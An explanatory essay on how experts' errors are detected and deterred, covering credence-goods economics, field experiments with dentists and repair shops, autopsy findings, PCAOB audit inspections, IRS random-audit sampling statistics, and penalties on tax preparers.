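The theory of learning environments assumes that experts want to be right. Economists have also studied what happens when an expert knows the right answer but could earn more by giving a different one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) combines much of that work in a single model of credence goods.

In the model, a customer knows that something is wrong but not whether the problem is minor or major. The expert finds out, chooses a treatment and sends a bill. The major treatment fixes either problem but costs the expert more, while the minor treatment fixes only a minor problem. The expert can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or doing the minor treatment and billing for the major one.

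Two safeguards can prevent bad treatment. *Liability* means the expert has to fix the problem. *Verifiability* means the customer can see which treatment the expert carried out, though not whether it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that either is enough if customers are alike and stay with the expert who examined them.

Verifiability works through prices. Suppose the minor treatment costs a mechanic $40 and the major one $100. If he charges $60 and $120, he earns $20 either way and has no reason to lie. If he charges $60 and $150, he earns $50 on the major treatment and will recommend it to everyone. The condition for honest advice is an equal margin:

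*p*(major) − *c*(major) = *p*(minor) − *c*(minor)

where *p* is the price and *c* the cost to the expert. Customers who understand this can infer from the price list that the $60 and $120 mechanic will be honest and the other won't. Competition then pushes mechanics toward equal margins because customers avoid the rest.

A mechanic who is liable for fixing the car, but whose work the customer can't see, will bill everyone for the major repair. Because he receives the higher price anyway, he has no reason to do unnecessary work, so he does the cheapest repair that solves the problem. The customer gets the right repair even if the bill is false, and competition keeps the price down to about the average cost.

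If both safeguards are absent, the mechanic bills for the major repair, does the minor one and leaves some cars broken. Competition alone can't fix this, because customers can't tell an honest mechanic from a cheat. Second opinions can help where a diagnosis is cheap, but customers then pay for it twice. The safeguards also weaken when customers differ enough that an expert can profit by treating some of them badly.

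Tax clients can partly verify the service, because they can read the return and see which forms the preparer filed. Equal margins are less certain, because a preparer who charges by the form may earn more from adding a business schedule or a credit than the extra work costs, which gives them a reason to add one. Liability is weak for most mistakes, because the client remains responsible for the tax and the preparer may be hard to find by the time of an audit.

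Another assumption of the model is that bad treatment hurts the customer. But a tax client whose preparer claims too much usually gains, and the Treasury loses. Competition may then reward the wrong answer. If the sales worker in GAO's 2006 test had shopped around for the biggest refund, she would have chosen one of the five preparers who overstated it by $1,956.

The theory has done only moderately well in experiments. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 participants play buyers and sellers in a laboratory market. Liability made a large difference, but verifiability made little, although the theory predicts that both should work equally well. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but did not make treatment more efficient unless sellers were liable. If the same holds outside the laboratory, letting clients inspect the tax return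 would help less than making preparers liable for it.

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, also tested real experts by sending a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than one visit in four ended with a recommendation for unnecessary treatment. Dentists with spare capacity recommended it more often. The patient also varied his apparent social status, and dentists who got no special information from him recommended less unnecessary treatment when he seemed better off. The number of dentists nearby had no significant effect. A few dentists may have sincerely misread the X-ray, but such mistakes shouldn't be more common among dentists with spare capacity.

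*Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016) comes closer to isolating the motive. The researchers took computers with the same fault to 61 repair shops in Austria, and in some visits the customer mentioned that insurance would cover the bill. The average bill was about €129 with that remark and about €70 without it. Mentioning insurance can't make a technician less skilled or change the feedback he has had, so the difference must come from what he thought he could charge. The parallel with tax is fairly close, because a customer has little reason to object when someone else pays.

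### Missed diagnoses and autopsies

Dentists and repair shops may cheat, but a hospital doctor gains nothing by overlooking a fatal blood clot. Autopsies are therefore a better test of what happens when experts seldom learn of their honest mistakes. Shojania (2004), in *Autopsy Revelation*, reports that American hospitals had autopsied 40% to 50% of deaths a generation earlier, excluding forensic cases, but under 6% in 1994. *Agreement between clinical and anatomopathological diagnoses in pediatric intensive care* notes that teaching hospitals are supposed to autopsy at least a quarter of their patients who die. Most don't, so few doctors find out whether their diagnoses were right.

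When pathologists do perform autopsies, they often find that doctors missed something important. A major discrepancy means that doctors missed the main disease or the cause of death, and it is "class I" if the right diagnosis would probably have affected the outcome. Shojania and colleagues reviewed 53 sets of autopsies and found median rates of 23.5% for major discrepancies and 9.0% for class I discrepancies. More recently, *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (2026) reports a rate of 19.1% at one South African center. Shojania points out that a missed diagnosis isn't always a blunder, since some diseases present in unusual ways that a competent doctor would miss.

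Doctors and families choose which deaths to investigate, so autopsies are not a random sample of deaths. If doctors request autopsies mainly when they are puzzled, the error rate will be higher among autopsied deaths than among all deaths. Shojania and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing hospitals with different autopsy rates. Their model implies that a modern US hospital would find major errors in 8.4% of cases if it autopsied everyone who died there and in 24.4% if it autopsied only 5%. Shojania nevertheless considers the effect modest, and cites studies in which doctors had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would surprise them. A threefold difference does not look modest, although the 8.4% figure is an extrapolation.

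Autopsy figures reflect a second kind of selection, because everyone who has an autopsy has died. Reviews of the records of about 80,000 hospitalized adults, living and dead, across 22 studies put the rate of harmful diagnostic errors at only 0.7%. That rate probably misses some errors an autopsy would find, because it can't include those that left no trace in the records. Even so, autopsy figures are a poor guide to how often doctors misdiagnose patients in general.

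Errors seem to have become less common even as hospitals performed fewer autopsies. After adjusting for autopsy rates and the mix of patients, Shojania and colleagues estimated that major errors fell by about 19% per decade and class I errors by about 33%. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* also found a decline in 1,800 Berlin autopsies, with class I discrepancies falling by 15% between 1988 and 2008. But *Factors associated with misdiagnosis* found no significant decline over 14 years, with major errors in 30% of 289 autopsies, and *Post-surgical Autopsy Findings* found no clear trend in errors among patients who died after surgery.

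Two European university hospitals show how hard it is to connect such trends with checking. In Zurich, where pathologists still examined about nine in ten of the patients who died, major discrepancies fell from 30% in 1972 to 14% in 1992. In a German hospital, the autopsy rate fell from 88% in 1959 to 20% around 2000, and the misdiagnosis rate stayed at 11%. Autopsies may not explain the difference. Researchers in Zurich credited better diagnostic equipment and possibly better clinical skills for the improvement there. The German hospital was presumably choosing cases for autopsy more selectively by the end, so its unchanged rate could hide real improvement.

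More useful evidence comes from an intensive care unit that increased its checking. According to *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings*, the unit autopsied 53.3% of the patients who died during a three-year period, a higher share than in either of two earlier studies at the same institution. The discrepancy rate was 22.5% in the first study, 21% in the second and 23.1% in the latest. A higher autopsy rate should include more routine deaths and so lower the discrepancy rate even if the doctors learned nothing, but the rate did not visibly fall. Three studies of different patients can't rule out some benefit from the extra checking.

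### Inspections of company audits

Company auditors get far more regular feedback than tax preparers or doctors. They examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether investors can rely on those accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) re-examines parts of selected audits. It inspects audit firms with many listed clients every year and other audit firms at least once every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion.

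Such a deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors mainly check the auditor's method rather than the accounts themselves, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to the company's books. In 2024 they found deficiencies in 18 of the 64 Ernst & Young (EY) audits they inspected, and only one of those clients restated its accounts in connection with the inspection.

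The latest results, published in August 2026, show a remarkable improvement at the four largest firms. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and its companion reports on PricewaterhouseCoopers, KPMG and EY also say how inspectors chose the audits. Adding the four firms together gives these rates:

| Inspection year | Deficient among audits chosen for risk | Deficient among other audits | Deficient overall |
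|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) | 59 of 230 (26%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 50 of 255 (20%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

Inspectors pick about three-quarters of the audits because they look risky, so the overall rate probably exaggerates how often these firms' audits are deficient. They choose most of the rest at random, and a special team picks a few to study particular topics. The PCAOB warns that the sample isn't representative and that results may not be comparable from year to year. But a change in how inspectors choose risky audits can't explain the whole improvement, because the rate also fell among the other audits, from 12 of 59 to 1 of 64. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

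It may be the inspectors that changed. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the regulator for 12 years, makes the case for doubt in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The earlier trend would have put the 2025 rate at 14% to 17%, but it was 8%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can contest draft findings in private, and the final reports were dated across nine weeks instead of the usual single day. Kramer admits that the case for interference is speculative, but he finds a sudden improvement at all four firms even harder to believe.

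*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY attributes its record to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB still found deficiencies in 34% of the audits it inspected at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms after the Big Four, although both had improved since 2023. It also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

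None of that addresses the suspicion that inspectors went easy on the largest firms in particular. Results from abroad don't help the firms' case either. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more audits with problems in 2025 than in 2024, continuing a rise that began in 2022. The US figures may reflect better audits, softer inspections or both, and the public record isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

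The longer history also makes it hard to credit inspections with the improvement. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* describes a slow decline in deficiencies at the four largest firms during the 2010s, which is consistent with gradual learning. But the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and reached 26% in 2022. The PCAOB inspected these firms every year. It inspected 53 Deloitte audits in 2020 and 64 in 2025, so the amount of checking changed much less than the deficiency rate did.

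A comparison between firms is more favorable to frequent inspection. In 2024 the combined deficiency rate was 26% for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB inspects every year. The rate was 39% for all inspected firms, including those six, so it must have been higher than 39% for the rest. The PCAOB inspects most of those other firms only once every three years. But they are also smaller and have less money to spend on training and specialists, so they might do worse even with annual inspections.

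## What a sample of audits can and cannot show

A random sample of a few thousand audits can show how often a whole country's tax returns are wrong, to within a couple of percentage points. It shows almost nothing about any one preparer, and it can easily miss a rare but serious mistake. The results also depend on auditors, who make mistakes too and may finish years after the taxpayers filed.

### Random and targeted audits

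Suppose that 10,000 out of 100,000 tax returns are wrong. A screening program flags 5,000 returns, of which 3,000 are wrong. If a tax agency audits 500 of the flagged returns, it should find about 300 errors. If it audits 500 returns drawn at random from all returns, it should find about 50. The targeted audits recover much more tax for the same work, and they may deter more cheating. But their 60% error rate applies only to flagged returns, so the agency needs the random audits to estimate the overall rate of 10%.

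The screening program also misses 7,000 wrong returns in this example. An agency that audited only flagged returns would never learn what those 7,000 have in common, so its screening would keep missing them. Random audits catch some of them, and the agency can use what it finds to improve the screening.

The IRS has done this with preparers. Masken's *IRS Preparer-Level Treatment Tests* describes a statistical model that predicts which sole proprietors' returns misstate business income. IRS researchers built it from random audits of 2006 and 2007 returns, and it performed as they expected on audits of 2008 returns. It replaced filters that IRS specialists had devised from experience, which the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration had criticized for not being based on data. An outside evaluator found that the model did better than random selection by seven standard deviations.

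The IRS then singled out preparers as suspicious if they handled at least 20 sole proprietors' returns and the model flagged more than half of them. Masken admits it is "virtually impossible" to tell whether the preparer or the client caused the errors, but a preparer with that many flagged returns is probably at least partly responsible.

### How the IRS picks returns at random

The estimate that 60% of paid preparers' returns contained errors comes from the IRS's random audits, called the National Research Program. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) explains how the IRS chose returns for tax years 2017 and 2019.

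IRS researchers divided all individual returns into 88 groups, using features such as income and whether the taxpayer ran a business. They calculated each group's sampling rate by dividing the number of returns they wanted by the number they expected to receive. A contractor then entered a starting value into a statistics program, which generated 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1. Each week, computers sorted the incoming returns by taxpayer number and gave each one the next random number on the list. A return went into the sample if its number was no higher than its group's sampling rate. In TIGTA's example, a return with the number 0.00085 is selected because its group's rate is 0.0072.

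TIGTA investigated because a news report had questioned whether the selection was random, and concluded that it was. A second contractor reran the programs with the original seeds and got the same returns. The contractor also found a programming error, unnoticed since 2010, that made the computer reuse random numbers. The selection was still random, but the IRS would have drawn different returns if the program had worked as intended.

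A bigger weakness appeared when the IRS ran short of auditors. It cut the 2017 sample from 11,581 returns to 8,607 and then to 4,000, and the 2019 sample from 10,954 to 4,000. It used new seeds to decide which returns to keep, but nobody recorded the seeds beforehand. Someone who can try several seeds before choosing one can make sure that a particular taxpayer stays in the sample, and the draw will still look random to anyone who repeats it later. TIGTA found no misconduct. IRS researchers suggested choosing future seeds in front of outside witnesses.

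A sample of 4,000 is about one return in 40,000. Even when the samples were larger, according to Masken, the IRS selected less than 0.01% of returns. This sounds hopelessly small, but precision depends on the number of returns audited and hardly at all on the share. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of audits. With an error rate of 60% and 4,000 audits, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, whether the country files one million returns or 161 million. Dollar amounts are harder to pin down because a few returns are wrong by huge sums. GAO estimated that sole proprietors who understated their income in 2014 and 2015 did so by about $13,500 on average. The margin of error on its dollar figures was as high as 28%, even with samples of up to 14,200 returns a year.

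The small share matters a great deal, though, for finding bad preparers. A preparer with 98 clients has about one chance in 400 of having any client in a sample of 4,000, and about one in 340,000 of having two. If all preparers had the same number of clients and all returns were equally likely to be selected, only two or three of the country's 870,000 preparers would have two clients in a year's sample. The real number must be somewhat higher because some preparers are much busier than others.

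When the IRS wants to assess a particular preparer, it typically audits about 30 of that preparer's clients. If 60% of paid preparers' returns are wrong, an average preparer's 30 returns would include about 18 wrong ones. But if the IRS chose the 30 returns at random, finding 18 wrong is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 41% to 77%. The audits would expose a terrible preparer, but the IRS couldn't reliably use them to tell a fairly good preparer from an average one.

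### How many checks it takes to find an error

If a share *e* of returns is wrong, a return chosen at random is right with probability 1 − *e*. The chance that *n* such returns are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 5% of answers are wrong, checking a random sample of 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 60 are correct is (0.95)⁶⁰, or about 0.05.

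The same formula answers a question that comes up whenever an inspection finds nothing: how high could the error rate still be? A conventional answer is the rate at which a clean result would have happened only 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

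If an auditor checks 300 returns and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%, though not necessarily zero. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

All this assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor detects only a fraction *d* of errors, each check finds an error with probability *de*, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on *e* of about 3/(*dn*). For example, if the auditor finds half of the errors, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is probably below about 2%.

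| True error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error | Checks if the auditor notices only half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At the error rates that random audits have found among paid preparers, auditing four returns is enough to find a mistake, but rare mistakes are harder to find. Suppose a mistake as harmful as the largest one in TIGTA's 2008 test, which added almost $6,000 to a refund, happens once in 1,000 returns. An agency that audited 300 returns would miss it about three times out of four. To be reasonably sure of seeing it once, the agency would need to audit about 3,000 returns, which is as many as the average preparer completes in 30 years.

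Finding a rare mistake in a sample of audits doesn't show precisely how common it is. An agency that found three such mistakes in 3,000 audits could say only that the rate was probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per 1,000.

The formulas also assume that the checks are independent, but they aren't when one person repeats the same mistake. Suppose an agency audits 30 clients of each of ten preparers, looking for a deduction that some preparers wrongly believe in. A preparer with that belief would presumably apply it to every client. If all 300 returns are clean, the agency has learned about only ten preparers, and as many as 26% of all preparers could still hold the belief. It would learn more by auditing one client of each of 300 preparers.

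### Auditing some kinds of return more heavily

The IRS gives some returns a higher chance of a random audit than others. TIGTA reports that for tax year 2017, the chance was 1 in 58,692 in a stratum of 65.6 million returns and 1 in 138 in a stratum of 46,630. Returns with higher incomes were more likely to be selected, partly because there are fewer of them and partly because the IRS was more interested in them. The IRS also uses unequal chances when it samples returns for its general statistics. For those samples, it considers how many returns are in a stratum and how much they vary, and it takes every return in some strata. Auditing more returns from a varied group makes sense because a small sample may not represent the rest of the group.

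Unequal chances would distort the overall error rate if the IRS simply counted errors. Take the two strata above and suppose, with invented results, that auditors find errors in 447 of the 1,118 returns sampled from the first and 236 of the 337 sampled from the second. Lumped together, 47% of the audited returns are wrong. That is too high because the second stratum supplies 23% of the audits but less than 0.1% of the returns. The remedy is to count each audited return as many times as the number of returns it stands for:

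(447 × 58,692 + 236 × 138) / (65,617,400 + 46,630) ≈ 40%

This works for any set of known chances. A wrong return with a 1-in-138 chance of selection counts as 138 errors if it is selected and as none if it isn't, so on average it counts as one. The same is true of every other wrong return that could be selected, so the estimate is unbiased. But a return with no chance of selection never counts. This nearly happened to a whole category of returns in tax year 2019, when the program failed to recognize a new form for older taxpayers. The IRS had to select about 770 of their returns separately.

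The IRS now uses machine learning to decide which returns to sample more heavily. According to GAO, the IRS's models score each return for the risk of an error and the likely change in tax. For tax year 2021, the IRS used these scores to draw two samples. It chose 1,500 returns at random from groups formed partly by how much they might reveal about new kinds of errors, so every return had a chance of being selected. It then chose 2,500 of the remaining returns because they seemed likely to produce a large change in tax.

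The first sample can support an estimate for the whole country, while the second is closer to a targeted audit. If the IRS takes only the highest scores, weighting can't turn the results into an overall rate, because most returns never had a chance of selection. So 4,000 audits may reveal less about ordinary returns than it appears. The random audits used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the EITC, but the redesigned samples have included fewer than 500 a year. For an error rate near one half, this drop raises the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to more than 4, even before allowing for unequal chances of selection.

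IRS officials expect better information about high-income taxpayers in return. They have also considered combining the random audits with the agency's targeted audits, which are much more numerous, but this would require a statistical correction for how the IRS chose the targets. In May 2025, the officials told GAO that work on a process for validating the sampling models was on hold because of other priorities.

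### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor can overlook a real error or find fault with a correct return. If the auditor detects a share *d* of real errors and wrongly faults a share *f* of correct returns, the error rate that the audits report will be

*de* + *f*(1 − *e*)

Suppose 10% of returns are wrong, and auditors catch half of those but also fault 5% of the correct ones. The reported error rate will be 9.5%, close to the true rate because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But nearly half of the taxpayers faulted will have filed correct returns, and half of the wrong returns will go undetected.

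Some evidence of wrongly faulted returns comes from people who took the IRS to court. *Study of Tax Court Cases In Which the IRS Conceded* (MacNabb, 2012), done for the Taxpayer Advocate Service, examined cases in which an IRS examiner had denied the EITC, the taxpayer had petitioned the Tax Court, and the IRS had then conceded in full without a trial. The study used a random sample of 256 of the 734 such cases in fiscal 2010.

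In 50 of the 256 cases, the examiner had rejected documents that a more senior IRS employee later accepted. The IRS manual usually listed these documents as acceptable. In 13 cases, the examiner had misapplied the law. The risk of a trial, which can lead an agency to concede a case it thinks it should win, was the reason for the concession in only 13 cases. The taxpayers in the 256 cases had an average income of about $17,000 and had claimed an average credit of about $3,500. In 99 cases, the taxpayers waited an average of nearly a year and a half for their refunds.

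Most of the other mistakes seem to have started with missing evidence. Of the 201 taxpayers who supplied documents the IRS accepted, 136 did so only after going to court, although 83 of those had already spoken to an examiner. MacNabb suspects that examiners had not explained clearly what they needed. Nearly all of the cases began as audits by mail, in which a taxpayer who calls the IRS may speak to a different examiner each time. If the taxpayer never replies, the IRS disallows the credit, so a valid claim can look like an error in the audit records.

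None of this gives an error rate for auditors. The IRS eventually accepted the claims of all 256 taxpayers, so the sample left out every correct denial and every wrong denial that nobody contested. The 734 concessions amount to roughly one for every 700 EITC audits in a year, but few people go to court, so many wrong denials probably go uncorrected. At the other extreme, a 2004 study by the Taxpayer Advocate Service found that 40% to 45% of claimants recovered some of the credit when the IRS reconsidered their audits, but people who ask for reconsideration probably have better cases than those who don't. The true rate of wrong denials presumably lies between these figures, a range too wide to be very useful.

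A better test would be to have specialists review a random sample of completed audits, including those in which the examiner found nothing wrong. An agency could also slip returns with known errors into auditors' caseloads, much as undercover investigators have done with tax preparers.

### Estimating what auditors miss

The IRS estimates how much unreported income its auditors fail to find using a statistical method called detection-controlled estimation, which the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed around 1990. The method relies on differences in auditors' skill. If some auditors find much more unreported income than others on similar returns, the others must be missing some.

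If three examiners each audit 100 similar sole proprietors, they might find average unreported income of $10,000, $8,000 and $3,000, for an overall average of $7,000. If the first examiner found everything, the other two found 80% and 30% of what was there. The true average would then be $10,000, and the agency should multiply what the audits found by 10/7. Real caseloads differ, so the method uses a statistical model to adjust for differences between the returns and then estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. According to GAO, the IRS generally can't estimate an examiner's performance unless that examiner has audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income.

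For 2014 to 2016, the random audits implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of income tax a year. Detection-controlled estimation, which adjusts for tax that auditors miss, raised this to $278 billion. For sole proprietors' income, the figure rose from $34 billion to $80 billion. If the adjusted figures are right, auditors found 52% of the missing tax overall and 43% of the missing tax on sole proprietors' income. These are shares of dollars, so they may differ from the share of wrong returns that auditors notice.

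The adjusted figures could be too low or too high, and IRS researchers told GAO that they didn't know which. The method can't add back income that even the best examiner misses, such as money in a hidden bank account. But if the "best" examiner is merely the one who most readily accuses people of hiding income, the method wrongly treats the other examiners as having missed that income. The figures could also be wrong if managers give the best examiners the most suspicious returns in ways the model doesn't capture, since those returns would contain more hidden income to find.

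Having a second examiner repeat some audits would help, but officials told GAO that the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice. The agency tried a less intrusive check on taxpayers with incomes above $30 million. Examiners who specialize in very wealthy people and the examiners who normally conduct the random audits reviewed the same returns, and each group noted what it would investigate. The specialists generally picked out different issues. If the regular examiners all miss those issues, the adjustment won't account for them either.

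The auditors don't appear to learn from the estimates either. GAO found that officials in the division that conducts the audits were unfamiliar with the method. The researchers who used it did not tell those officials where auditors seemed to be missing things, so the auditors, like many preparers, were getting little feedback on their mistakes.

The IRS does not publish a margin of error for its estimates of unpaid tax. It says this is because it uses several methods and then projects their results into later years (IRS, 2023). In July 2025 it told GAO that it was working with an outside group on a new way to estimate what auditors miss, which it planned to use in a publication due in summer 2026.

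### What an old error rate says about the present

Even a good estimate takes a long time to produce. The IRS published its estimates for tax years 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, six years after the last of them. It first had to wait for people to file, then select the returns, finish the audits and check the data.

The IRS has tried to fill the gap with projections. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projection for 2022 still relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The IRS adjusted those results to match the kinds of returns people filed in 2022, accounting for changes such as growth in self-employment income. But it generally assumed that people were as honest and careful with each kind of income as before. When the IRS announced that the rate at which people pay voluntarily "remains steady," it was therefore partly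 reporting its own assumption, and a sudden increase in cheating after 2016 would not have shown up in the projection.

How much this matters depends on how fast behavior changes. Suppose the true error rate can drift by one percentage point a year in either direction. A sample of 4,000 audits might measure the rate to within 1.5 points, but after six years the truth could be another 6 points away. A sample of 400 audits has a margin of nearly 5 points, yet it would be the better guide if the results were available within the year. Auditing more returns reduces sampling error but does nothing about drift, and it may make the delay worse. (An AI model that its developer replaces every few months would leave no use at all for a six-year-old error rate.)

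Paid preparers' error rates seem to have changed little in the past, so an old figure may still be a reasonable guide to their work. Relying on one is riskier now, because the IRS lost about 27% of its audit and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, according to The Fiscal Times. Some taxpayers and preparers may become less careful if they notice the loss, and nobody can yet measure whether they have become less careful.

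The IRS was supposed to publish its next tax gap estimate, for tax year 2023, in fall 2025, but *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reports that it had not appeared by September 19, 2026. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to concentrate on the unpaid tax that the IRS could realistically collect. Johnson, who started the IRS's current research program on detecting underreported tax, thinks reviewing the estimates may be worthwhile but shouldn't delay publication. *Tax Fraud* (GAO, 2026), published later that September, still had to use 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of the total tax owed.

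The missing estimate would cover a year before the staff cuts, so it would serve mainly as a baseline. If audits of 2025 returns take as long as those of 2016 returns did, the IRS will publish the results in about 2031.

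## How penalties, warnings and licensing affect preparers' errors

Fines have probably done little to reduce tax preparers' errors, because the IRS seldom imposes them and collects less than a fifth of what it imposes. In a randomized trial, warning letters that cost under a dollar each led to fewer suspicious-looking returns, but the trial didn't check whether those returns were wrong. The case for licensing rests largely on a comparison of Oregon with other states. A bill to set minimum standards for preparers passed the Senate in September 2026 but still needed the House's approval.

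### When a knowing error pays

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated breaking the law as a gamble that people take when they expect to come out ahead. For a preparer who makes an error on purpose, the gamble pays if

*g* > *p* × *c* × *F*

where *g* is the preparer's gain, *F* is the fine, *p* is the chance that the IRS imposes it and *c* is the share of the fine that the IRS collects. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

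Suppose a preparer can earn an extra $100 by inflating a client's refund, perhaps because the client pays a higher fee or comes back next year. Section 6694(a) of the tax code sets a minimum penalty of $1,000 for understating a client's tax on the basis of an unreasonable position. If preparers always paid their penalties, a 10% chance of a $1,000 penalty would cancel out the gain, since 10% of $1,000 is $100. If the IRS collects only 15% of what it imposes, each penalty costs the preparer $150 on average, and the chance would have to be about 67% to cancel out the gain.

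Strictly speaking, a preparer who pads a refund knowingly falls under section 6694(b), which covers willful or reckless conduct and has a minimum of $5,000. The IRS would have to prove the preparer's state of mind, but the required chance is much lower:

| Minimum penalty | Chance needed if the IRS collects everything | Chance needed if it collects 15% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, unreasonable position | 10% | 67% |
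| $5,000, willful or reckless conduct | 2% | 13% |

The real chance is far below these figures. According to TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Lacks a Coordinated Strategy* (2018), the IRS imposed 901 penalties of these two kinds in 2016, totaling $36.4 million. That averages about $52 for each of the roughly 700,000 registered preparers, of which the IRS would collect about $8 at the 15% rate. Most preparers presumably don't cheat, so the risk for those who do must be higher than this average. But even if one preparer in ten cheated and those preparers received all the fines, each would expect to pay about $78 a year, less than the gain from a single padded refund.

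Delay lowers the expected penalty further. A 2012 IRS review found that five to seven years typically passed between an audit and when the IRS assigned the preparer's unpaid penalty to a collection officer. To someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a $1,000 fine six years away is worth about $560 today.

Preparers risk prosecution as well as fines. IRS criminal investigators obtained 204 indictments against preparers in fiscal 2016, and the average sentence for those convicted of fraud was 22 months. Hardly anyone would accept such a sentence for $100, but prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a preparer who inflates a few refunds.

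Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to taxpayers in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In their model, a taxpayer with tax rate *t* pays a higher rate *π* on any hidden income that the authorities find. If the chance of detection is *p*, hiding at least some income pays when *pπ* < *t*. With a tax rate of 25% and a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, *π* is 30%, so reporting all income is the better choice only if the chance of detection is above 83%. Since the IRS audits about 0.3% of individual returns, the model seems to predict that nearly everyone will cheat.

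But taxpayers report nearly all of their wages. The model can explain this if *p* is the chance of detection for a particular kind of income, since that chance is close to 1 for wages and much lower for cash.

### How often the IRS investigates and collects

The IRS received 9,479 complaints about preparers in fiscal 2016. Its regional coordinators, who decide which preparers to investigate, received 951 referrals that year. About half came from examiners who had noticed something during an ordinary audit, and a fifth came from complaints. The coordinators turned 140 of the referrals (15%) into investigations, in which the IRS audits a group of the preparer's clients.

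Only 107 of the 140 investigations were approved and went ahead. By April 2018, 29 of them had ended, 12 without any penalty. The IRS completed more criminal investigations of preparers in fiscal 2016 (248) than it opened civil ones, although criminal cases are harder to prove and the agency had about three times as many civil examiners as criminal investigators. Some of the rejected referrals may have had no merit, and the IRS may have visited or written to some of those preparers instead. TIGTA also found that the seven regions used different criteria, so whether the IRS investigated a preparer depended partly on where the preparer worked.

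The IRS fails to collect most of the money it charges preparers in penalties. From 2012 to 2015, it collected $46.3 million of the $317.2 million in penalties on individual preparers, or 15%. According to the magazine The Tax Adviser, the Center for Taxpayer Rights found that by January 2025 the IRS had collected 18.85% of the $66.5 million in penalties on non-credentialed preparers for tax years 2018 to 2021. The higher rate may not mean that collection improved, because the earlier figure includes credentialed preparers and the IRS had different lengths of time to collect.

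TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed in Assessing and Enforcing Internal Revenue Code Section 6694* (2013) examined why so much in preparer penalties goes unpaid. The IRS had suspended collection on 584 accounts, sometimes for more than one reason. In 243 cases the debt was below the IRS's thresholds for pursuing it. In 227 the preparer couldn't afford to pay, and in 149 the IRS couldn't find or contact the preparer. Forty-five preparers had died. The IRS has ten years to collect, after which it writes off the debt.

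TIGTA recommended that the IRS track what it collects from preparers and use the results to set priorities. The IRS refused, saying that these cases already had high priority, that tracking them would require expensive computer work, and that tracking alone wouldn't bring in more money. The last point is fair, but without tracking, the IRS can't easily tell whether its penalties change preparers' behavior.

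The IRS had agreed to develop a single strategy for dealing with preparers. According to GAO, IRS officials said in June 2025 that they couldn't because of staff cuts and a reorganization, and the strategy was still not in place that December.

### Why larger fines may not help

In May 2007, Congress raised the minimum penalty for tax preparers from $250 to $1,000 for taking an unreasonable position, and from $1,000 to $5,000 for willful or reckless conduct. GAO ran one undercover test before the change and one after, and preparers got 17 of 19 refunds wrong in each. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the larger fines did not have a dramatic effect.

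One limit on fines is the preparer's ability to pay. If the most the IRS can recover from a preparer is *A*, the expected penalty is

*p* × min(*F*, *A*)

A preparer with $3,000 to his name loses at most $3,000, whether the fine is $5,000 or $50,000. Raising it makes no difference to him, and it makes the IRS's collection rate look worse. The 15% figure is therefore misleading if one applies it to every preparer. Someone with a house and a well-known office can expect to pay most of a fine, while someone who rents a storefront from January to April may pay nothing. (Larger fines might help with the 243 debts that the IRS considered too small to pursue.)

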